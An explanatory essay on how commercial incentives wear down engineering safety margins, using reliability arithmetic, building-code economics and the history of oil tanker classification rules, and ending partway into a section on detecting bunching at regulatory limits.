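# How incentives wear away engineering safety margins, and how to redesign the rules with numbers

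## What a safety margin is and who pays for it

A safety margin is the difference between the load a design can withstand and the load its designers expect it to face. Engineers build margins into bridges, ships, aircraft, boilers and buildings, and in most of these fields a law or technical code sets the minimum. Margin costs money because it requires thicker steel, more concrete or a heavier airframe. It helps only in the rare event that a load is higher, or a part weaker, than anyone planned for, and the people who benefit often had no say in how much margin to buy.

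### Load, strength and the factor of safety

A load is anything a structure has to resist, such as traffic, wind, waves or the pressure of steam in a boiler. A structure's strength is the largest load it can resist before it fails. The factor of safety is the strength divided by the expected load, and the safety margin is the difference between them. If a beam breaks at 150 tonnes and engineers expect a load of 100, it has a factor of safety of 1.5 and a margin of 50 tonnes.

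Builders added spare strength long before anyone put a number on it. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) traces the term "factor of safety" to an engineering manual of 1858. He also lists the standard reasons for the extra strength: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, imperfect theories of failure, unknown ways of failing, and human error. The margin also has to cover ageing. Steel rusts, cracks grow and owners add weight, so a structure often has its largest margin on the day it opens.

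Engineers disagree about whether the safety factor covers human error. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, a NASA briefing (Modlin and Zipay, 2014), lists analysis mistakes, poor design and the use of the wrong material among the things the factor does not cover. The dispute is partly about what designers may rely on. A beam with 50% to spare will survive a 20% error in the arithmetic, whatever the code-writers intended, but a designer who counts on that has already used up the margin. If a larger error halves the strength of a part with a factor of 1.5, the factor falls to 0.75 and the part fails under its ordinary load. Thorburn and MacArthur, two structural engineers writing in 1993, thought that too much attention to factors hid this danger, and that gross error was the greatest risk to the public.

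According to Modlin and Zipay, American military aviation adopted the figure of 1.5 in the early 1930s without being able to support it statistically. Engineers had noticed that aeroplanes with about that much spare strength were flying safely.

### The reliability index

A factor of safety leaves out how sure anyone is of the two numbers in it. Suppose that tests on many beams of one design give an average strength of 150 with a spread of 15, where "spread" means the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a single result from the average. Suppose also that the load averages 100 with a spread of 20. The reliability index measures the gap between the averages in units of their combined uncertainty, using a formula that the University of British Columbia's *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024) credit to a 1969 paper by C. A. Cornell:

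reliability index = (average strength − average load) ÷ √(variance of strength + variance of load)

Variance is the spread squared. Here the gap is 50, the variances are 225 and 400, and the square root of their sum is 25, so the index is 50 / 25 = 2.0. If strength and load vary independently and follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the chance that load exceeds strength is about 2.3%. That chance drops steeply as the index rises. Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) equates an index of 3.09 with one failure in a thousand and 4.26 with one in a hundred thousand.

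| Strength (spread) | Load (spread) | Factor of safety | Reliability index | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (15) | 100 (20) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 150 (9) | 100 (12) | 1.5 | 3.33 | 0.04% |
| 130 (9) | 100 (12) | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 125 (9) | 100 (12) | 1.25 | 1.67 | 4.8% |

Two beams can both have a safety factor of 1.5, yet one fails about once in 44 cases and the other about once in 2,300. The difference comes entirely from how well the makers control the steel's strength and how well the engineers know the load.

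Better knowledge can therefore justify a smaller factor, up to a point. Once the spreads have fallen to 9 and 12, a designer can cut the factor to 1.3 and keep the public's risk at 2.3%, as before. A factor of 1.25 would make failure twice as likely as it was before the tests improved, and more than a hundred times as likely as it would be if the designer had kept 1.5. Knowing more about the product also reduces risk only so far. If a maker removed all variation in strength and the load kept its original spread of 20, a factor of 1.5 would give an index of only 2.5.

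These percentages are less certain than they look. If the normal curve is replaced with a lognormal one, which cannot fall below zero and has a longer upper tail, the failure chance in the second row rises from 0.04% to about 0.11%, even with every average and spread unchanged. As Hansson points out, engineers often have too few test results to tell which curve is right. The choice hardly affects the results near the average, but it greatly affects them in the tails, where failures happen. He adds that a calculation can hardly correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that engineers need probabilities for setting priorities and comparing measures, and safety factors for dangers to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability.

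### Who pays, and who bears a failure

The Duke notes also give a rule for choosing the margin. The best design has the smallest total expected cost, which is the cost of building plus the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of failure. Extra strength raises the building cost and lowers the expected cost of failure.

Suppose that for the beam with spreads of 9 and 12, each unit of strength costs $1,000 and a collapse costs $10 million. The cost of strength plus the expected loss from collapse is lowest at a strength of about 150, so a builder who paid for everything would choose a safety factor of 1.5. A builder who expects to pay only a tenth of the cost of a collapse would minimize their own costs at a strength of about 138. This saves the builder some $12,000 but raises the chance of collapse from 0.04% to 0.5%, which adds about $48,000 of expected loss, nine-tenths of it borne by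 other people.

In construction, the developer who pays for a safety margin usually sells the building within months or a few years, before most of the storms it will face. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves*, a large American study of protection against floods, storms, fires and earthquakes, divides the affected parties into developers, title holders, lenders, tenants and the surrounding community. It estimates that designing new buildings beyond the code, where this is cost-effective, saves $4 for every $1 spent. But as the trade magazine ENR (2018) reported, the largest benefits go to tenants, which gives developers little reason to spend the extra money. The study does count developers, as a group and over the long run, among those who come out ahead, but that average does little to help one developer bidding against another now.

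Owners have a weaker form of the same problem. Keith Porter (2019), in *Written Questions and Answers after the Sept 10, 2019 Webinar*, notes that he might pay to strengthen his house and then sell it before a hurricane hits. Porter, who led the research for *Mitigation Saves*, rejects the common belief that the government pays for the damage. Federal money mostly repairs public buildings. An uninsured homeowner bears most of the loss from a flood, and if the owner defaults, the bank bears the loss beyond the owner's equity.

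### Why buyers do not simply pay for more

Builders would sell safety margin to buyers who wanted it and could see it, but a buyer viewing a flat can't judge the frame behind the plaster. A weak building looks like a strong one until it comes under heavy load.

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) gives a simple version of his argument, which also applies to houses. Suppose half the houses for sale are strong and half are weak. Buyers value a strong house at $300,000 and a weak one at $200,000. A strong house costs its builder $260,000 and a weak one $180,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $250,000. Builders of strong houses would lose at least $10,000 on each, so they leave the market.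 Only weak houses remain, even though buyers would have paid a profitable price for a house they knew to be strong.

Sellers of good products can show their quality by offering guarantees or by spending money on a visible signal that would be too expensive for sellers of poor products to copy. Both methods work better for a used car that may break down next month than for a building whose worst storm may come in forty years, when the builder may no longer exist.

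Some of this has happened in English housing. *Building a Safer Future* (Hackitt, 2018), the official review after the Grenfell Tower fire in London, described a "race to the bottom" in which the main motive was to build quickly and cheaply, and some firms used ambiguous guidance to game the system. The review called for buyers and tenants to have a clear view of the true condition of what they were getting. It also blamed ignorance, muddled responsibilities and weak penalties, so price competition was only part of the problem.

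### What a minimum standard does

A minimum standard is the lowest margin that a law, code or rulebook allows. The International Code Council's *Effective Use of the International Building Code* describes the code, which is a model for local building law, as a set of minimum requirements. The text published by the Florida Building Commission gives the code's purpose as "a reasonable level of safety". In Akerlof's market, a minimum standard that bans the weak houses lets buyers safely pay $300,000 again, so the strong houses come back.

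Buyers know that every house meets the minimum standard, but they still cannot see which houses exceed it. A designer who spends more on safety must charge more than rivals for a benefit buyers cannot see. The likely result is building to the minimum, which means designing to exactly what the standard requires. In the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, Hansson describes a natural parallel in trees. Those with large reserves of strength stand up better to storms but can lose the competition for light to taller, more slender neighbours. The engineer J. Lawrence Lee (2009) writes in *Reactions to Infrastructure Failures* that economic pressure will keep pushing safety factors toward the least "that we as engineers will accept."

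Building to the minimum is legal, and may be sensible if the minimum is a good one. But safety can fall while the standard stays the same. If half of all designs have a factor of 1.8 and half have 1.5, and price competition moves everyone to 1.5, the average margin shrinks without anyone breaking a rule. Any wrong assumption behind the minimum also becomes a flaw in every design. Oil tanker hulls had a further problem, because the bodies that wrote the rulebooks also competed for customers.

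Raising the minimum for everyone removes the penalty on the careful designer, and it can be cheap. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimates that improvements to American codes since 1990 have added about 1% to construction costs. Porter estimated that a stronger earthquake minimum for California would add 1% to 2% (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Porter complains of meeting engineers who argue that designers may as well do the minimum because no building can resist every earthquake, and who ignore the options in between.

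### Error, justified reduction and incentives

A margin can be thin for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which of them is at work.

The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis is a case of honest technical error. It collapsed on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. The NTSB's federal investigation report, *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge*, traced the failure to gusset plates, the flat steel plates that join a truss's members, which the design firm had made too weak. They were half an inch thick and should have been an inch, according to MPR News' *NTSB investigators surprised by what they found* (2008). Neither the firm's quality control nor the government reviewers noticed the missing calculations. Later work added lanes and thickened the roadway from 6.5 to 8.5 inches, and construction materials were on the deck on the day of the collapse. Lee argues that nobody had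 anything to gain from the weak plates, and that too many people would have had to break the rules to save money this way deliberately. Incentives still had a small part in his account. Inspectors had known for years that a plate was bulging, but a proper redesign would have been slow and expensive, and everyone came to regard the bulge as normal because the bridge stayed up.

A reduction in a safety factor is justified when it follows from new knowledge. In 1999 the American code for pressure vessels lowered its main design factor from 4.0 to 3.5. The Hendrix Group Reporter, an engineering newsletter, attributes the change to half a century of progress in steelmaking, toughness, welding and inspection. ASME, the engineering society behind that code, has explained that detailed stress analysis can replace a larger factor "which really reflected lack of knowledge". European concrete rules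 set explicit conditions for a reduction. Guidance from the Institution of Structural Engineers allows a designer to reduce the factor on concrete strength from the usual 1.5 to 1.4 if the factor on the reinforcing steel also comes down to 1.1, the variation in concrete strength falls to 10% of the average, and the builder has a quality-control system that can achieve and record that consistency.

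An incentive-driven reduction lowers the factor without reducing the uncertainty, because whoever decides keeps the saving and passes the risk to others. In their briefing, Modlin and Zipay advise engineers to refuse when a programme manager asks for a lower factor. They estimate that going from 1.5 to 1.25 cuts an aircraft's structural weight by 10.5%. That is a valuable saving, given that NASA was paying $50,000 for each pound it removed from the Space Shuttle. They would instead have the manager tighten manufacturing tolerances and hand-pick better material, which both reduce the uncertainty, and look for needless caution in the load estimates.

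A firm that wants a thinner margin for reasons of price can often find a refined calculation to support one. Its motive is hard to prove, especially from the drawings for a single structure, but whether the uncertainty has fallen is easier to check. If a designer cites better steel as the reason for lowering the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.25, someone can ask for the test results, put the new spreads into the formula, and see whether they support 1.25 or only 1.3.

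## Oil tanker hulls: from competing rulebooks to common rules

For most of the twentieth century, the bodies that set minimum standards for oil tankers competed with one another for ships to approve. From about 1960 they allowed lighter hulls, and by 1990 many nearly new ships were cracking. Three of the largest bodies agreed in 2001 to stop competing on strength, and a common rulebook took effect in 2006.

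### Who writes the rules, and who pays

A classification society writes structural rules for ships, checks designs against them and inspects each hull during construction and in service. The twelve members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) class more than 90% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to its *Annual Review 2024* (2025). A society's certificate confirms only that the ship complied with the society's rules when it was surveyed, and IACS warns that it does not guarantee safety or seaworthiness.

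The shipyard pays the classification society during construction, and the owner pays for surveys after delivery. The US National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991) describes the societies as competing non-profit groups whose boards are made up mainly of shipowners. The societies' rules largely determine how much steel a hull needs, and steel is a major part of a ship's price. A society with lighter rules can therefore offer yards and owners a cheaper ship.

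Jack Devanney (2006), a former MIT academic who spent some thirty years buying, building and running large tankers, traces this arrangement in *The Tankship Tromedy*, a hostile history of ship regulation. In 1760, London's marine insurers set up a register that graded ships so that they could price the risk. Shipowners thought the grades too strict and in 1799 published their own register, which gave almost every ship the top grade. Insurers ignored the owners' register, but it took sales from theirs just as inspections were becoming more expensive. In 1834 a reorganised Lloyd's Register made up the shortfall by charging shipowners for surveys.

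In 1873 the secretary of Lloyd's Register told a Royal Commission that his society had classed nearly all the ships built in the colonies until five or six years earlier, when Bureau Veritas began competing for the same customers. He said Bureau Veritas would class a ship for a year longer than Lloyd's Register did, giving nine years instead of eight, or eleven instead of ten. The result, he said, was "an inferior class of ships". He had reason to exaggerate, because Bureau Veritas was taking his business, but he also admitted that his own society had been making concessions.

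National habits limited this competition for decades. British ships went to Lloyd's Register, American ships to the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) and Norwegian ships to Det Norske Veritas (DNV). That changed when owners began using flags of convenience, registering ships in countries with which they had little connection. In the late 1930s American law barred American ships from trading with countries at war, and the government quietly let owners move their ships to the Panamanian flag. After the war, many owners registered in Panama and Liberia for cheaper crews and lower taxes. Those countries left nearly all inspection to the societies, and the owner of a Liberian ship could hire any society and switch to another if a surveyor made difficulties.

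In July 1960 Lloyd's Register published new rules that reduced scantlings, the required dimensions of plates and beams, and removed most limits on tank size. The other societies quickly did the same. Devanney attributes the change to competition. The National Research Council puts more weight on advances in engineering in the 1960s, when naval architects learned to calculate wave loads and stresses that they had previously handled by rule of thumb. But its committee adds that designers cut their allowances for unknown factors partly to keep costs down, and that the lighter ships generally had less room for building errors, poor maintenance or unusual events.

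Tanker buyers were changing too. Before the First World War, oil companies built nearly all tankers for their own cargo and expected to keep them for life. Devanney found that 27 early Standard Oil tankers lasted 36 years on average, not counting ships lost at sea or in the war. By the mid-1960s, independent owners, who hired their ships out to oil companies, held three-quarters of the fleet. An independent owner, like a property developer, could sell before a thin safety margin caused trouble.

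### How much steel came out

The National Research Council compares the weight of typical tankers with their deadweight, the weight of cargo, fuel and stores a ship can carry. Over three decades, ship weight per tonne of deadweight fell from 0.36 to 0.13 tonnes. Most of that drop could be an effect of size rather than a loss of strength. If a tanker's capacity grows eightfold and its shape stays the same, its plating area grows only fourfold. With plates of the same thickness, the weight of steel therefore grows as the two-thirds power of capacity. The last column of the table applies this rule to the 1940s ship.

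| Decade | Deadweight (tonnes) | Ship's own weight (tonnes) | Own weight per tonne of deadweight | Weight expected from size alone (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 16,500 | 6,000 | 0.36 | 6,000 |
| 1950s | 50,000 | 12,000 | 0.24 | 12,600 |
| 1960s | 100,000 | 27,000 | 0.27 | 19,900 |
| 1960s | 200,000 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 31,700 |
| 1970s | 300,000 | 40,000 | 0.13 | 41,500 |
| 1970s | 500,000 | 65,000 | 0.13 | 58,300 |

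Apart from the 100,000-tonne ship, the real weights are within about 12% of this simple estimate. That does not prove that margins held up, because a longer hull bends more in waves and needs thicker plates, so a giant tanker with a small tanker's plating would be weaker. The ships differ too much in size for anyone to separate this effect from any loss of margin using these figures.

Shell made a fairer comparison, which the journalist Roger Vielvoye reported in *Watching the World Another Tanker Issue* (1990). It estimated that a new very large tanker (200,000 tonnes or more) contained 4,500 tonnes less steel than one of similar size from 15 years earlier. Shell had some interest in this result because it was a known advocate of keeping old, well-maintained ships. But Devanney's figures are similar. He puts the hull steel of a decent 250,000-tonne tanker of the older type at about 32,000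 tonnes and that of its successor at 26,000 to 28,000 tonnes, a fall of between an eighth and a fifth.

Some of that reduction had a technical justification. Yards were replacing ordinary steel with high-tensile steel, which carries more stress before it bends permanently, so a thinner plate can resist the same single large load. But the stronger steel gave much less protection against the damage from waves bending the hull back and forth millions of times.

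### The cracks

Repeated loading causes fatigue, in which a crack starts, usually at a small flaw in a weld, and grows slightly with each wave. High-tensile steel does little to slow a crack at a weld, and thinner plates raise the stress there. Engineers commonly assume that the number of loads a welded joint survives falls with the cube of the stress. By that rule, 10% more stress shortens the joint's life by a quarter, and 20% more by about two-fifths.

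The societies had early warning of this. In *The Fatigue Problem in Shipbuilding in the Light of New Investigations*, Nibbering and Scholte (1976) reported on tests by laboratories in several European countries. In one set of welded test pieces under heavy repeated loading, a crack appeared after 1,600 cycles and was 20 millimetres long after 20,000. They judged the weight savings that societies allowed for stronger steel "probably too optimistic from a fatigue point of view", and noted that cracks in service had already forced some societies to correct their rules.

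The savings still went further. Tanker orders collapsed in the late 1970s, and Vielvoye describes yards turning to high-tensile steel in the early 1980s to offer prices that might tempt owners back. In 1990 Mitsubishi recalled six very large tankers, all less than five years old, after finding cracks in the cargo tanks of one. Tozawa, Nakashima and colleagues, in *On the Characteristics of Wave-induced Pressure and Local Stresses*, measured stresses on a similar ship at sea because inspectors had found a "considerable number" of fatigue cracks in the side stiffeners of that generation of tankers.

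Tankers on the Alaska route also cracked. Devanney cites a Berkeley study that counted more than 3,600 cracks in ten of them, though thin steel was not the only possible cause. The US Coast Guard found most of the cracks in the newer ships but attributed this to the older ships being shorter (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Poor welding, badly shaped joints and the rough seas of the Gulf of Alaska also contributed.

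Devanney's best evidence comes from two of his own ships, both built in 1976. Mitsubishi, which later had to recall its tankers, built the *Hellespont Embassy*, and in 18 years his company never found a crack in her. A Dutch yard built the *Hellespont Enterprise* to a design approved by Lloyd's Register, and she was cracking before he bought her. He estimates that another 6,000 tonnes of steel, costing about 4% of the ship's price, would have made her as good as the *Embassy*. She also cracked because the yard had fitted brackets to only one side of each main frame, so the plating on the other side flexed like a hinge. His company added matching brackets and saw no more cracks there in the seven months before an Iraqi missile destroyed the ship.

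### Why no society could tighten alone

Owners who wanted a sturdier ship had to pay more than the cost of the extra steel. Each yard drew up a standard design that just met the minimum, had a classification society approve it, and treated anything stronger as a special order. *A question of rules*, an article in The Motorship, describes "significant cost penalties" for departing from the approved design. These charges partly covered new drawings, steel orders and cutting programmes, but yards with full order books could also charge more because they did not need to accommodate special requests. Bernard Anne, the head of Bureau Veritas's marine division, had faced such charges as a shipowner in the 1980s. According to Marine Link's *BV Calls Suggestions Nonsense* (2002), a rival society urged him to reduce the weight of steel in his ships by using more high-tensile steel. He refused, and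 his company paid extra for the heavier ships.

Devanney describes how the minimum fell. The rulebooks let a yard depart from a requirement if its own detailed calculation, called "direct analysis", showed that the alternative was just as good. Yards employed teams of engineers for these calculations, and in his experience they never submitted one that called for more steel. Once a society accepted a reduction, it could not easily withdraw it without casting doubt on ships it had already approved. Competing yards then priced their next ships on the lighter design, and the other societies had to accept it or lose work.

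Devanney says that by 1997 a very large tanker built to ABS's minimum requirements weighed 500 to 800 tonnes more than one built to the rules of DNV or Lloyd's Register, and ABS was losing owners as a result. He puts the owners' saving from the lighter ship at $25,000 to $50,000. That looks too low, since the extra steel would cost $250,000 to $400,000 at the $500 a tonne he uses elsewhere, but even $400,000 is only half a percent of the price of an $80 million ship. ABS responded by loosening its rules. It had required tanks to withstand the sloshing of a liquid as dense as seawater, and it lowered the assumed density by about 12%, below that of many crude oils.

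Two years later Devanney tried to make himself the society's customer by offering to pay its fees on a set of new tankers. Two of the three Korean yards were ready to lose the order rather than agree. He then required every ship to satisfy both the ABS and the Lloyd's Register rules, and kept the right to choose between the two societies until just before construction began. He told both that whichever did the better job on one ship would get the next. Their surveyors began to decide doubtful points in his favour, but this effect faded when only one ship was left to award. This is one owner's account, but the surveyors' shift is hard to explain by engineering, because only the promise of future work had changed.

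In 2003 the president of ABS, Robert Somerville, made the same complaint publicly in Maritime Reporter's *Classification Societies What Should be the Role of Class?* He objected to yards playing societies off against each other over 250 tonnes of steel in a ship weighing 38,000, less than 1% of the total. He thought any society that tried to reform the system alone would fail. Bureau Veritas did raise its own deck strength requirements without waiting for the others, but Anne admitted that no society could impose such a change on the world's fleet.

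Opinions differed on whether competition had ruined the rules. The National Research Council reported a majority view that shipowners' interest in reliable hulls had kept the rules at a high technical standard, but it acknowledged strong pressure to produce the cheapest adequate ship. Germanischer Lloyd, the German classification society, told Maritime Reporter in 2003 that ten years of its own records on double-hulled tankers showed no significant trend of structural failures from poor design or fabrication. But a repair yard in Dubai had told Devanney that large double-hulled tankers needed an average of 200 tonnes of new steel at their five-year survey, mostly because of cracks. Germanischer Lloyd was defending its own approvals, Devanney was campaigning against the system, and neither published the underlying records.

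### The common rules

Pressure for change came partly from the societies' customers. The tanker *Erika* broke up off the French coast in December 1999. In early 2001 the oil companies' marine forum and the tanker owners' association Intertanko asked the main societies for better surveys, more openness and closer cooperation. That March, ABS, DNV and Lloyd's Register announced a ten-point plan. Its central idea, according to Maritime Reporter's *The Rules are About to Change*, was that societies should not compete on standards. The three societies put about $15 million into writing a shared set of tanker rules.

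At first the classification societies meant to standardise only the main structural dimensions. Vaughan Pomeroy of Lloyd's Register explained that they soon had to cover the whole hull, including small local parts, to end competition on steel weight. If each society had kept its own rules for the bow or the stiffeners, yards could have looked for savings there.

The new rules, for double-hulled tankers at least 150 metres long, changed how designers worked out the required steel:

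- **Loads.** All the societies use the same wave loads and methods of calculation, so a yard can no longer look for the one with the mildest assumptions.
- **Corrosion.** The designer calculates strength from the thickness that should remain after years of rusting, then adds an allowance on top. A plate that needs 15 millimetres to carry its load might get 3 more. The allowances come from a large set of measurements on real ships, and the limits for replacing worn steel are in millimetres instead of the older percentages.
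- **Fatigue.** Hull details must have a calculated fatigue life of at least 25 years in the North Atlantic, among the roughest waters for shipping, where the usual design life had been 20 years. The checks cover places with a history of cracking, such as the ends of the long stiffeners.

The three societies then tested the draft by redesigning existing tankers to meet it. In the results Devanney reproduces, steel weight rose by 2.4% to 6.0%. The largest ship gained 800 tonnes, or 2.8%, which is less than a fifth of the 4,500 tonnes in Shell's comparison. However, the ships were of different types, and some of Shell's difference reflected stronger steel.

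The increase in steel was modest because the societies promised a ship at least as robust as their current rules required, and those rules had already been through decades of competition. Devanney wanted at least 15% more steel and expected yards to "optimise" the extra 3% away. He also objected that the rules still required detailed computer modelling of only three tanks amidships, even though engineers could by then model a whole hull on an ordinary computer. Pomeroy defended the weight by saying that the new rules moved steel to where it did the most good, and that some parts could safely be lighter than before.

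The societies had planned to start in July 2005, but IACS adopted the rules that December, together with a separate set for bulk carriers, and both came into force in April 2006 (Maritime Professional, *IACS Releases Common Structural Rules for Comment*, 2012). Different groups of societies had written the two sets using different technical approaches, so IACS began to merge them in 2008. It adopted the merged Common Structural Rules in December 2013 for ships ordered from 1 July 2015 (The Maritime Executive, *IACS Council Adopts New Harmonized Common Structural Rules*, 2013). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, then checked the merged rules against its goals for ship strength. Its auditors found the assumptions about how crews handle ships in heavy weather insufficient (DNV, *Updates of the IACS Common Structural Rules (CSR)*), and IACS changed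 the rules for ships ordered from July 2017.

### Objections to a single rulebook

Bureau Veritas, which the three-society plan left out, attacked the plan while it was being written. In Marine Link's *Bureau Veritas Welcomes OCIMF Support* (2002), Anne called it a commercial move to dominate the market and said it would "stifle competition and stifle innovation". In the same statement, he supported common basic dimensions if all the members of IACS developed them together. IACS adopted the rules for all its members three years later, which addressed most of his complaint.

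His worry about innovation is stronger if it includes the correction of mistakes. When every society uses the same assumption, there is no rival rulebook to expose an error in it. The common rules take their wave loads from a standard IACS table of North Atlantic seas, which the societies also use for many other ships. In the mid-2010s, IMO auditors found that IACS had not shown that this table, based on old statistics, properly represented the North Atlantic. IACS replaced it in 2023 with one that combined computer reconstructions of past seas with recorded ship tracks.

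The new table set off another dispute. Captains steer around storms, so the recorded tracks pass through milder seas than a ship would meet if a storm caught it. In *Current status of IACS Rec.34/Rev.2* (2024), Cyprus, Greece, Malta, Hong Kong, three shipping associations and the Royal Institution of Naval Architects argued that the table no longer described the worst conditions and made no allowance for higher waves in a warmer climate. In IACS's *Comments on document MSC 109/4/1* (2024), the societies replied that their data were less uncertain than the older wave heights, which sailors had estimated by eye. Both statements can be true, because precise data on the seas that ships usually meet may still understate the seas severe enough to break a ship.

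The auditors again found too little evidence and recommended a revision. IACS is redesigning existing ships to see how the new loads change the steel they need, as Cho (2025) outlined to bulk carrier owners in his *Presentation on CSR updates*. Early results indicate that some structural details need strengthening. IACS expects to publish revised rules in July 2027 and bring them into force in July 2029.

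In this dispute, shipowners' associations asked for harsher assumptions, which would make ships heavier and more expensive. This supports the National Research Council's point about owners' interest in sound hulls. It also fits the earlier history, since a stricter common rule removes the penalty on careful owners.

### Casualties since 2006

IACS reports a "dramatic improvement in casualty statistics" since it introduced the common rules. It attributes this to the rules together with a stricter survey programme and IMO standards for protective coatings in ballast and cargo tanks, but gives no figures that separate the three effects. Double hulls also replaced single hulls over much the same period, so a fall in accidents cannot show how much the extra steel contributed.

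The promised 25-year fatigue life will take longer to judge, because no tanker ordered under the 2006 rules will reach that age before the 2030s. Comparing the number of cracks found at routine surveys on ships of the same size and age from just before and just after the change could give an earlier answer. Devanney complained that owners, yards and societies preferred to keep such records private. He believed that Mitsubishi's 1990 recall became public only because it took enough tankers out of service to move freight rates.

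## Finding out whether incentives are shrinking the margin

Tanker hulls grew lighter while classification societies competed for customers, but engineering also improved in those decades, so the timing alone cannot prove that competition thinned the margin. To check the same suspicion in another industry, an investigator can collect the margins that builders actually provide, compare similar designs over time, look for clustering at the legal limit, and test other explanations.

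### Collecting and comparing margins

An investigator needs to measure the margin in finished structures, not the minimum in the code. The margins on designers' calculation sheets are not directly comparable, because engineers in different periods assumed different loads. Suppose a sheet from 1930 shows a beam with a strength of 200 tonnes and an expected load of 100 tonnes, a safety factor of 2.0. If engineers now know that the load is 125 tonnes, the real factor is 1.6. The investigator therefore has to recalculate every design in the sample with one set of load assumptions and one formula for strength. The investigator also needs to know how much loads and strengths vary, because a falling factor is a warning sign only if the uncertainty has not fallen with it.

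The designs also have to be similar enough to compare. Size alone explained most of the apparent fall in tankers' steel weight, and it can distort comparisons of bridges too. Sean Brady, a forensic engineer, notes that the deck of the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge, built in Washington State in 1940, weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot of length, against 31,000 for New York's George Washington Bridge of 1931. But Tacoma's deck was much narrower, so weight per square foot would be a fairer measure. After a bridge near Quebec collapsed in 1907, the Government of Canada's investigators compared drawings of the same main compression member from six large cantilever bridges.

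### Five bridge failures about thirty years apart

The best-known attempt to find such a trend is a 1977 study by Paul Sibly and his doctoral supervisor, A. C. Walker. They examined 143 accidents and picked out large metal bridges of well-established types that had failed about 30 years apart.

| Bridge | Year | Type | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | Cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties | Beams buckled sideways |
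| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | Iron truss | Wind load, for which the design allowed too little |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Steel cantilever | Compression members buckled |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Suspension | Wind set the light deck oscillating |
| Milford Haven, Wales | 1970 | Steel box girder | Plates buckled because of slight distortions and stresses left by welding |

Sibly and Walker thought the designers had followed the accepted methods and still failed, because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". An effect that hardly mattered in small bridges became decisive in large ones. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew that wind had wrecked earlier suspension bridges, so he gave his bridges stiff decks and extra stay cables. These worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and left them out. By the late 1930s several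 slender new suspension bridges were moving in the wind. Tacoma Narrows fell in a 42-mile-per-hour wind.

According to Petroski's chapter *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), Sibly found that each failure came at a time of longer spans, more slender structures, more confidence in analysis or lower factors of safety, and usually several of these together. Most periods of bridge-building would fit at least one of these conditions, and only the last measures the margin directly. The Open University's *Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge failure* describes designers gradually reducing their margins after the heavy bridges that followed the Tay disaster. But Tacoma Narrows met the accepted standard of its day. Recalculating its factor of safety for traffic and steady wind would have missed the danger, because nobody was calculating how the deck would oscillate, so a survey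 of margins has to cover ways of failing that the standard leaves out.

The regular timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The gaps between the failures were 32, 28, 33 and 30 years, and five random dates would be that evenly spaced only about once in 1,400 tries. But Sibly and Walker selected these failures from a much longer list by judging which ones belonged together. Fifteen failures at random dates contain 3,003 possible sets of five, and on average about two of those sets will be at least as evenly spaced. Sibly and Walker offered the interval only as a point for discussion.

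A larger weakness is that every bridge in the group had failed. Engineers tend to make any successful type of bridge longer and lighter, so an investigator can't tell whether this raises the risk without also studying the types that became longer and lighter but didn't fail. *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977) has the same gap, because it scored 23 major accidents but only one existing structure.

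In 1993 Henry Petroski, an engineering professor at Duke University, used the pattern to forecast that the next major bridge failure would come around 2000. He thought it would most likely involve a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers. Engineers had first intended such bridges for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s the spans were approaching 3,000 feet. Cables were also vibrating unexpectedly in wind and rain. *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, an Alaskan science column from the Geophysical Institute, predicted that a major bridge of this type would fail catastrophically, though almost certainly not the one in Sitka.

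No such collapse happened, but Petroski suggested in American Scientist (2004) that two footbridges had fulfilled the forecast. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris swayed on its opening day in 1999 and closed at once. London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000. The designers of both had allowed for the downward force of footsteps but not for the smaller sideways force. Once the deck began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more.

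The footbridges fit Sibly and Walker's idea of a neglected factor that becomes important, but neither fell down. Counting a closure as a failure makes it easier to find a match for any date. In 2007 a writer in Discover magazine suggested that the I-35W collapse in Minneapolis was the predicted failure, seven years late. Petroski disagreed, because undersized plates were not a new type of behaviour. He had forecast the wrong type of bridge, and his date was right only after he relaxed the definition of failure. Owners of cable-stayed bridges fitted dampers in response to the vibrations, which may be why those bridges stayed up. Petroski set the next test for about 2030.

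### Looking for bunching

Establishing a trend takes decades of records. A legal limit allows a quicker test, because a result just inside the limit passes and a result just outside it costs somebody money. If nobody is reacting to the limit, the number of results should change smoothly across it.

Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, applied this test to car exhaust inspections by private garages around New York City. On 1 April 2003 the state tightened its limits for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, most severely for cars built from 1983 to 1990. They compared each car's first completed test in the three months before and after the change, using about 213,000 tests of cars in that age group.

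| First completed test, cars built 1983–1990 | January–March 2003 | April–June 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean enough for the new limits | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Between the old and new limits | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Too dirty for the old limits | 14.7% | 15.0% |

If the cars and the testing had stayed the same, about 29% of cars would have failed under the new limits, but only 21% did. The share of cars between the old and new limits fell by 59%, and almost all of those cars tested as clean instead.

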